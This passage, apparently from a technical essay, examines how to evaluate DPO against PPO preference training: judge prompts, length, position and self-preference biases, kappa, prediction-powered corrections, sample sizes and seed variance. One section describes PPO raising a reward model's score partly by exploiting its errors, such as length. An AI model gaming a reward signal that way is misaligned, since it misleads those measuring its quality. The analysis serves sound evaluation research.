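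The evaluation could also have favoured DPO. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.7 and tested only the final checkpoint. In the 2023 experiment, a higher temperature hurt PPO much more than DPO, so testing at a temperature of 0 might have narrowed the gap. The choice of temperature seems unlikely to account for all 45 points, though.

The result on Reddit is therefore most likely due to a failed or badly configured run. It is a warning that PPO can easily go wrong with plausible settings, but it gives little reason to think that PPO inherently improves news summaries by making Reddit summaries worse.

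### Output diversity

A win rate also misses how varied a model's responses are. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at a temperature of 1 and measured how much they differed. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity in meaning between two summaries of the same article, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. Syntactic diversity measures the variety of words and phrases. These are the figures for the Llama models trained only on Reddit data:

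| | Semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Every form of preference training reduced diversity, and PPO reduced it most on both measures. In these figures, only GRPO's semantic diversity supports the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Their claim fits the results better when the training data came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote new summaries of the news articles. Each new summary counted as preferred over the original reference. PPO and GRPO then kept a semantic diversity of 0.22 and 0.25, while DPO, KTO and ORPO fell to 0.07 or 0.08.

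Training on the larger model's summaries also produced the highest win rates on news, at 83.4% for supervised fine-tuning alone and 78.5% for DPO. Many of the DPO model's summaries opened with "The article discusses" and then gave what the author describes or argues, including those of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology. GPT-5-nano was shown only one article at a time, so this repetition did not lower the win rate.

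## Choosing and checking the judge

What a judge can miss depends on the kind of judge. Researchers comparing DPO with PPO have used four kinds:

| Judge | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People | Training usually aims to satisfy human preferences | Errors they don't check, and small differences when there are few raters |
| General language model, such as GPT-4 | Thousands of verdicts at low cost, on any question the researcher chooses | Padding, and anything its prompt leaves out |
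| Held-out reward model | A graded score for every response | Faults it shares with the reward model used in training |
| Large "gold" preference model that also labels the training pairs | A known standard of success | Any difference between its preferences and people's |

A judge's random mistakes tend to shrink the measured lead of one method over another, but a systematic bias can change which method leads. Running more comparisons does not remove that bias, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out.

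### How the wording of a prompt changed the winner

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) checked GPT-4's judgements of Reddit summaries against people's. They compared PPO summaries sampled at a temperature of 0 with three other sets: DPO at 0.25, the SFT model at 0.25, and PPO at 1. They gave GPT-4 two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the post's most important points. In the concise prompt, they also told GPT-4 to mark down unimportant details and said that a good summary is precise and concise.

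| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, people with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

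With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO beat DPO by 53 to 47 under the simple prompt, but DPO beat PPO by 54 to 46 under the concise one. The human judges answered the exact question in the simple prompt, yet their win rate for DPO was closer to GPT-4's under the concise prompt. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that with the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

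This correction was sensible, but it meant choosing the prompt partly by its result on the comparison that mattered. Choosing it on other pairs of models would have been safer. The concise prompt would have come out 5 points ahead of the simple one on the SFT comparison and 1 point behind on the PPO temperature comparison, so the choice was probably sound.

GPT-4 also chose summaries from PPO at temperature 0 more often than people did in all three comparisons, with both prompts. If it had the same tendency when comparing model summaries with those written by the Reddit authors, the published results may understate DPO's lead over PPO.

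The human raters were a small and unusual sample of 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, who each judged 25 pairs. Two people judged each of the 150 pairs comparing DPO with PPO, giving 272 usable verdicts. Raters with other backgrounds might care less about concision.

### What an agreement rate can establish

GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 70% of the DPO–PPO comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 predicted one person's verdict about as well as another person's would have. These agreement rates don't show whether the disagreements between GPT-4 and people favoured one method.

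With the simple prompt, GPT-4 and people disagreed on 30% of verdicts, and their win rates for DPO were 11 points apart. If both figures cover the same verdicts, people chose DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO about 20.5% of the time, and the reverse happened about 9.5% of the time. With the concise prompt, disagreement rose to 33% but split much more evenly, at 18.5% and 14.5%. A researcher who picked the prompt with the higher agreement would therefore have picked the simple one, which reversed the human result.

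High agreement can also come largely from chance. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 on 83% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the first without reading anything would have agreed with them 83% of the time. GPT-4's 85% or 86% is barely better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge chooses each side. With the concise prompt, kappa is about 0.40 for the PPO temperature comparison, where agreement was 85%, and about 0.56 for the SFT comparison, where agreement was only 79%. For people judging DPO against PPO, kappa is about 0.28.

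Newer studies often validate their judges less thoroughly. Karouzos and colleagues checked GPT-5-nano's judgments on question answering, using 60 items and three annotators for each of two forums. Its judgments matched those of individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.55. They did not check its judgments on summaries, where PPO's results were strangest.

They also found that the prompt's wording still matters with a recent judge. On cooking questions, they used a second prompt to ask the judge whether an answer was helpful and whether it suited a cooking forum. A DPO model trained on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while one trained on cooking answers from a larger model rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The gap between them grew from 14 to 21 points, although the answers had not changed.

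A judge's score on a general benchmark is a poor substitute for testing the judge on the task itself. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chat answers, and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer.

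On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement. With three equally common labels, however, correcting for chance would only reduce 83% agreement to a kappa of about 0.75. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, since the agreement figures exclude every pair that people called a tie. A DPO–PPO comparison may contain many such pairs, so researchers should report how they counted them.

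### How PPO and DPO lengthen responses

Length bias is a preference for longer responses regardless of what the extra text adds. It matters here because both methods can lengthen a model's responses by different amounts.

PPO raises a reward model's score, and reward models often score longer responses higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets, sorted the responses into 20-token bands and calculated how much the reward rose within each band. They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting responses with the SFT model's.

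| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT length, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| PPO length, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| PPO win rate against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Other results complicate the idea, which the last row might suggest, that the judge simply rewarded length. On web questions, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so training with the length reward must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the model towards descriptive text and away from repetition. They also found that PPO with rescaled rewards averaged 128 tokens and was almost level with the standard 230-token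 version, at 49%, so much of PPO's extra length did not improve its win rate.

DPO can greatly exaggerate a small length difference in its training pairs. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on the same dialogue and summary data that Rafailov and colleagues had used. Preferred responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 in the summary data. But the DPO models wrote responses about twice as long, and lower values of β made them longer still. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the DPO loss, and the paper's modified loss shortened responses by 10% to 40%.

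These studies used different models and mostly different data, so they can't show whether PPO or DPO lengthens responses more. A comparison of the two therefore has to report its own response lengths.

### Whether current judges still favour length

Recent measurements of length bias conflict, even for the same judges. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias had become a minor concern under standard pairwise prompts.

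In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested judges on 50 pairs of responses. One response in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, although Norman and colleagues had found all three almost unbiased. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response, at −0.12.

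The controlled test seems more relevant, despite its small size. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, and the two effects can cancel out in a correlation.

Newer judges may not be much better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and rank one another's answers. After adjusting for which model wrote the answer, answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank because they were more complete. Physicians had not finished checking the rankings, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect was bias.

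### Correcting for length

The most direct way to control for length is to sample several responses from each model and judge only pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. This requires the two models' response lengths to overlap, and on two of Singhal and colleagues' datasets the SFT and PPO lengths hardly overlapped. It can also select untypical responses. For example, the shortest of ten responses from a verbose model may be one that failed to answer half the question.

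Regression uses all the pairs. In a simplified form, the researcher fits

$$P(\text{judge prefers DPO}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta L)$$

where ΔL is the DPO response's length minus the PPO response's. The length-controlled win rate is σ(a), the model's prediction for two responses of equal length. Suppose that DPO wins 60% of comparisons, that its responses average 40 tokens longer, and that b is 0.01. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 0.405 inside σ, and length accounts for about 0.40 of that, so the controlled win rate is about 50%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes that a correction of this kind brought an automatic benchmark closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models.

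The correction assumes that b reflects only bias. If DPO writes longer answers on prompts where there is more useful content to include, b will also capture quality, and removing it will penalise DPO for good answers. The correction also assumes a straight-line relationship. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) objects to this assumption in work on reward models and fits a flexible curve instead. When lengths barely overlap, the prediction at ΔL = 0 is for a case that almost never occurred in the data.

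A deeper objection is that correcting for length may remove a real advantage. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis in which longer responses won mainly because they contained more information, which someone asking for help with an essay may want. The correction makes more sense for summaries, where brevity is part of the task.

A third approach is to train each method to produce responses of several lengths, rather than adjust the verdicts. Park and colleagues added $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$ inside the σ of the DPO loss, which weakens the update when the preferred response is longer. Some of these models matched the average length of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5 but had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. PPO's reward can include a length penalty, but when Singhal and colleagues tried one, training failed on two of their three datasets.

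Plotting win rate against average length then allows a comparison at equal length, much as a reward–KL frontier does at equal divergence. Equal divergence does not guarantee equal length, since Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. I̶f̶

 the raw and length-controlled win rates favour different methods, a study should report both along with the average lengths.

### The order of the responses

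Judges can also favour a response because it comes first or second. Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias helps neither method on average, but it still adds noise.

Norman and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Yet Qwen was the most consistent judge when questions were repeated in the same order (reliability 0.992), so repeating them this way does not reveal position bias.

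A judge that is little affected by answer order on one task may be strongly affected on another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split between first and second answers. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of news summaries in which order affected Haiku's judgement, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict after a swap on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. Eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of responses containing advertising, averaged a 31% error rate after a swap, and the best had 24%.

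The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a tie when the verdicts conflict. The reported win rate then depends on how ties are handled. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, DPO wins in both orders on 30, PPO wins in both on 20, and the verdict changes with the order on 50. Counting each tie as half a win gives DPO 55%, while dropping the ties gives it 60%.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about these reversals, because they occur mostly when two texts are close in quality. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of school reading texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two judges' rankings of the texts matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. This is reassuring for ranking texts that vary widely in quality, but less so for comparing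 DPO and PPO models with the same starting point, whose responses may often be close. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more when the systems are similar.

Scoring each response separately against a rubric avoids this problem, but the order of the rubric items can affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), even for the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, balancing the order changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases.

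### A judge's preference for its own style

In Ansari and colleagues' study, all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers carried no model names, and adding the names reduced the effect by less than 0.1 places. Hiding names therefore gives little protection against this bias, probably because the judges respond to style or reasoning habits.

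Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each judge's rankings of its own answers, so it doesn't isolate bias towards other models in the same family.

If DPO and PPO start from the same SFT model, a judge's bias towards that model's family should help both. But one method may gain an unfair advantage by moving closer to the judge's style during training. In Spangher's benchmark, for example, the policies, the reward model and the judge were all Gemma models. An algorithm that was especially good at raising the Gemma reward could have scored well with the Gemma judge for qualities that people don't value. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and post-training data as two factors in self-preference, which is a reason to avoid a judge that also labelled the preference pairs or wrote the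 SFT examples.

Formatting can have a similar effect. When Soumik gave five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting such as headings and lists, four strongly preferred the markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. If only one method has learned to write lists, it is worth judging both methods' responses again with the formatting removed.

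### Judging with PPO's own reward model

Reusing PPO's reward model as the judge can favour PPO over DPO, because only PPO was trained to raise that model's score, including where the score is wrong. The model's advantages as a judge are that it already exists and scores responses quickly.

Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and the two have equal variance across responses. If PPO shifts probability towards high-scoring responses until the average score rises by 2 points, about 1 point of that rise is quality and the rest is error. A DPO model that gained 1.3 points of quality and no error would be better, but its score would be 0.7 points lower. In practice, DPO learns some of the same errors from the same labels, which reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. Using DPO's implicit reward as the judge would unfairly favour DPO.

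Length is one likely source of shared error. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 SFT responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues and found a strong correlation between score and length. If PPO training against such a model made responses longer, the same model, used as the judge, would score them higher for their length.

A held-out reward model is fairer, especially if it has a different base model and different training pairs. Two reward models trained on separate halves of one dataset can still learn the same habits from the people who labelled it. Using a gold model to label the pairs for both methods is also fairer, provided PPO trains on a separate reward model fitted to those labels.

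### A validation procedure

Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone using a judge should at least report kappa, judge each pair in both orders, repeat the test three or more times and use two different kinds of benchmark. A DPO–PPO comparison also needs human labels on the responses being compared. The following procedure would have caught most of the problems above.

1. **Fix the rules before judging any test responses.** Write down the judge's exact version, the treatment of ties, any length correction and at least two prompts. One prompt should ask the plain question and another should ask for concision. Choose the main prompt using other pairs of models. If the prompts favour different methods, the judge has not settled which is better.

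2. **Have people label the pair that matters.** They should compare DPO directly with PPO on at least 300 prompts, at the temperatures used for the main result. Another 100 prompts for each method against the SFT model would show whether the judge favours one of them. An easy comparison, such as PPO at two temperatures, can detect a broken judge but says little about close pairs.

3. **Use two raters per prompt and ask them the judge's question.** The second rater shows how much people disagree. If the raters and the judge answer different questions, the study should say so.

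4. **Run two judges from different model families on the same responses.** Each should use every prompt and see each pair in both orders.

5. **Report each pair of systems separately.** Give the human and judge win rates, agreement, kappa, average lengths, and how many disagreements favoured each method. Pooling would let high agreement on an easy pair hide a bias on the DPO–PPO pair.

The figure of 300 is based on how precisely the labels can measure a judge's bias, the difference between its win rate and the human one. If the judge and people disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$. With one human verdict per prompt and disagreement on a third of the prompts, the margin is 9.2 percentage points for 150 prompts, 6.5 for 300 and 3.3 for 1,200. By this measure, the 2023 study had enough verdicts to detect the simple prompt's 11-point bias against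 DPO, but not to tell whether the concise prompt's 4-point difference was real.

A researcher can also use the human labels to correct the judge. Suppose DPO's win rate is 54% when the judge compares thousands of prompts, and on the 300 labelled prompts its win rate is 4 points higher with human verdicts than with the judge's. The corrected win rate is then 58%, but its margin of error is at least 6.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the 300 human verdicts alone. This simple correction gives a smaller margin than the human labels alone only if the judge's verdicts differ from people's on fewer than about a quarter of the prompts. GPT-4's verdicts differed on 30% to 33% when it compared DPO with PPO. For a pair that close, paying for more human labels may be a better use of the budget.

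## How many prompts, raters and training runs a claim needs

A win rate comes from a sample of prompts, so it differs by chance from the rate the same two models would have on all prompts of that kind. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If a judge prefers DPO on a share $w$ of $n$ prompts, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of $w$. For a win rate near 50%, the margin is 9.8 points with 100 prompts, 6.9 with 200 and 3.1 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

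### Ties and shared prompts

If a tie counts as half a win and $t$ is the share of ties, the win rate becomes $m = w + t/2$ and its standard error $\sqrt{(w + t/4 - m^2)/n}$. In Xu, Fu and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred PPO on 42 prompts and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. Counting ties as half a win gives PPO 56%, with an interval of 48% to 64%. Dropping them gives 58%, but reduces $n$ to 72 and widens the interval to 47% to 70%. PPO's lead over 50% is 1.4 standard errors either way, so the treatment of ties changes the size of the lead but hardly affects the strength of the evidence.

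When a study compares two methods through their win rates against a common reference, it should use the same prompts for both. Some references are so weak that both models beat them, and some so strong that neither does. With shared prompts, this variation cancels out. If only DPO wins on a share $b$ of the prompts and only PPO on a share $c$, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is

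$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the earlier example of 100 posts, model A beat the reference on 61 and model B on 57, with 11 posts where only A won and 7 where only B did. The standard error of the 4-point difference is 4.2 points. If each model had a separate set of 100 posts, the standard error would be 6.9 points, and each set would need 2.7 times as many posts to match the precision of the shared set. Even with shared posts, it takes about 430 to reduce the margin of error to 4 points.

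The analysis can easily lose the pairing between two models' results on the same prompt. Confidence intervals are commonly computed with the bootstrap, which redraws the sample at random many times and recomputes the result each time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises redrawing whole prompts to keep both models' results on each prompt together.

### The 272 human judgments

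In the 2023 human study, people preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the 95% confidence interval would be 52% to 64%.

The judgments were not independent, because Rafailov and colleagues assigned two raters to each of 150 comparisons. When one summary is clearly better, both raters tend to choose it, so a second verdict on the same pair adds less information than a verdict on a new pair. The raters agreed 65% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between their verdicts. This correlation raises the variance by about a quarter and widens the interval to 51–65%. If the two raters had always agreed, the study would in effect have had 150 judgments, and the interval would be 50–66%.

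Raters also differ in taste, and at 25 pairs each, only about 11 people made these judgments. If individual raters' preference for DPO varied around the average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval would be 49% to 67%, and only more raters could narrow it much. DPO's lead with human judges is therefore likely but not certain. Win rates for each rater would show whether the differences between them matter.

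The same study's comparison of PPO with the SFT model provides even weaker evidence. People preferred the SFT summaries in 43% of 122 judgments, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 52%. Because that interval includes 50%, the judgments don't establish that PPO improved on the model it started from.

### A judge that is right 70% of the time

Spangher chose 200 prompts per comparison from a calculation that gave 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Spangher doesn't state the size, but 200 prompts would suit a true win rate of 60% and a judge that makes no mistakes. The actual judge was about 70% accurate.

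To see what this does, let $w$ be the true win rate and suppose the judge is right with probability $a$ whichever method wrote the better response. It picks DPO in two situations:

1. DPO's response is better, on a share $w$ of prompts, and the judge is right. This contributes $aw$.
2. PPO's response is better, on a share $1-w$, and the judge is wrong. This contributes $(1-a)(1-w)$.

Adding these gives

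$$\text{observed} = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,w$$

which is $0.3 + 0.4w$ when $a$ is 0.7. A true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, and a perfect record of 100% appears as 70%.

The number of prompts needed for 80% power, testing at the usual 5% level, is about

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the win rate the judge is expected to report. At $p = 0.60$ this gives about 195, and at $p = 0.54$ about 1,225. With only 200 prompts and the 70% judge, power falls to about 20%, so the study would miss a true 60% win rate four times out of five.

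| Judge's accuracy | Prompts to detect a true 60% | Prompts to detect a true 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 195 | 785 |
| 90% | 305 | 1,225 |
| 80% | 545 | 2,180 |
| 70% | 1,225 | 4,905 |

Turning the formula round recovers the true rate from the observed one:

$$w = \frac{\text{observed} - 0.3}{0.4}$$

The correction raises PPO's 58% on summaries in Spangher's benchmark to 70%, which puts it 20 points above 50% instead of 8. The margin of error grows by the same factor of 2.5, from 7 points to 17, so the correction removes bias without making the result any more certain.

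GRPO's 75% on summaries becomes 112.5%, which is impossible. Chance could explain this, since 75% is only about 1.5 standard errors above the ceiling of 70%. The judge may also have been more accurate on GRPO's summaries than on average, or its mistakes may have favoured them.

### When the judge's mistakes favour one method

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever method wrote the better response. Suppose DPO writes longer answers and the judge favours them. The judge picks DPO on 80% of the prompts where DPO is better, but picks PPO on only 60% of those where PPO is better. If each method is better on half the prompts, the judge is right 70% of the time, but DPO's observed win rate is 60%. The formula would then put DPO's true win rate at 75%, when it is 50%.

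Separate accuracies for the two sides fix the example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$w = \frac{\text{observed} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is the chance that the judge picks DPO when people do, and $q_0$ is the chance that it picks PPO when people do. If $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.6$, an observed DPO win rate of 60% is corrected to 50%. Researchers estimate both chances from a small calibration set of responses with human labels.

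The denominator measures how informative the judge is. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the two accuracies. A judge's accuracy measured on one model's responses is therefore risky to reuse for another's.

Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges marked each model's answers separately as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen's.

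| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared accuracies | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so ordinary error bars didn't reveal the error. The estimate in the last row, from a method called PPI++, has the right sign but is much too large.

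In maths, the models were only 0.3 points apart, and the judges' accuracy did not differ clearly between them. Correcting the scores with a shared calibration still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a check for equal judge accuracy as a way to spot possible problems with sharing the calibration, not as proof that sharing it is safe.

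### Correcting the judge with a few hundred human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the formal name for the simple correction at the end of the validation procedure, and it avoids estimating the two accuracies. PPI++ adds a weight λ:

$$w = \text{human}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\text{judge}_{\text{all}} - \text{judge}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

The estimate is the human win rate on the labelled prompts, plus λ times the difference between the judge's win rate on all prompts and its win rate on the labelled ones. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose people prefer DPO's output on 58% of 300 labelled prompts, while the judge prefers it on 54% of those prompts and 56% of all prompts. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is 58% + 0.4 × (56% − 54%) = 58.8%.

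Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for verdicts with two outcomes, no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ unless it makes further assumptions. The table shows 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated from the published variance formulas for 300 human-labelled prompts, unlimited judge verdicts and a true win rate of 50%.

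| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 13.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| PPI | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

If a judge is 70% accurate, even unlimited verdicts from it reduce the margin of error by at most half a percentage point. The Rogan–Gladen correction does better than human labels alone only when the judge is at least 85% accurate. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges reached that accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

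That standard may be unattainable when two models are closely matched. If two people agree on only 65% of DPO–PPO comparisons, even a judge that always picks the response most people prefer will match a single person's verdict at most about 77% of the time. Collecting several human verdicts per prompt and using the majority would raise the limit.

Rogan–Gladen does have one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike PPI, it stays unbiased when the labelled set and the test set have different true win rates, as long as the judge's two accuracies are the same in both. A DPO–PPO study can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of the test prompts. PPI and PPI++ then remain valid even if the judge favours one method, because the human labels cover the same pairs of responses.

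### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

The intervals so far describe two particular trained models. A claim about DPO and PPO as methods also has to allow for training runs that would have turned out differently with another random seed, which sets such things as the order of the data and the responses PPO samples. With $k$ runs of each method and $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

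$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{DPO}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{PPO}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}}$$

where the first two σ's are the standard deviations between runs of each method. More prompts shrink only the last term.

Suppose the two methods are equally good on average, and retraining either one moves its true win rate against the reference with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher trains each method once, tests each model on its own set of prompts and calculates an interval that allows only for the prompts:

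| Prompts per model | Chance of a "significant" difference |
|---|---|
| 200 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

The extra prompts make the false finding more likely. With 10,000 prompts, the researcher measures very accurately that one model is better, then credits the method for a difference caused by the seed. Five runs of each method on 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 for one run of each on unlimited prompts. Detecting a real 3-point difference between the methods with 80% power would take about 16 runs of each, even with unlimited prompts.

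### How much results vary between seeds

Few comparisons of DPO and PPO measure this. In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment sweep, only fine-tuning on preferred completions had repeated seeds.

The largest variation is among Huang and colleagues' four 1B PPO runs, two of which failed. The accuracy of their reward models varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points across seeds at each size. Stable reward-model accuracy therefore does not guarantee stable PPO runs.

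Direct methods can be steadier. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train models to describe internal activations in words. Over five seeds, DPO raised the score for capturing the gist by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. But the variation depends on the method and the test. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, trained a 9B Qwen model twice with SimPO and twice with KTO:

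| | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.2%, 57.2% | 47.8%, 50.3% |
| Questions with four events | 57.0%, 55.0% | 35.0%, 41.5% |
| Questions with six events | 31.5%, 32.0% | 14.5%, 14.5% |

SimPO's runs have identical overall scores but differ by 2 points on four-event questions. KTO's two runs differ by 6.5 points on those questions, or 13 of the 200, although they tie on six-event questions. Results on one subset can therefore depend more on the seed than the overall scores suggest.

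Studies of other kinds of training show how much results can vary between runs. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Two reinforcement learning methods averaged 42.8% and 40.4% over five seeds, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Five seeds are enough to separate them, but a single run of each would have been borderline. In *PRIOR* (2026), the standard deviation over three GRPO runs was 0.19 points from one SFT model and 1.08 from another. With so few runs, a ratio that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it only suggests that the starting model affects stability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed in a fine-tuning recipe and found that training variance was about twice the error bar that studies usually quote.

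Repeating the evaluation of a finished model measures sampling noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models with 20 sampling seeds each, and scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on tests of only 30 or 40 problems. Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

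### Many comparisons at once

A study that tests 20 independent differences at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false finding when no real differences exist. Testing three methods at five temperatures and four checkpoints already produces 60 win rates.

Spangher's main results are 72 win rates, for 18 algorithms on two tasks with two judges, without intervals or repeated seeds. With 200 prompts, 18 equally good algorithms could easily differ by 13 points from best to worst by chance. The range with the larger judge was 40 points on summaries and 27 on dialogue, so some of the trained models were better than others. The order at the top is much less certain. GRPO led DPO on summaries by 75% to 69%, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors if the two results are independent.

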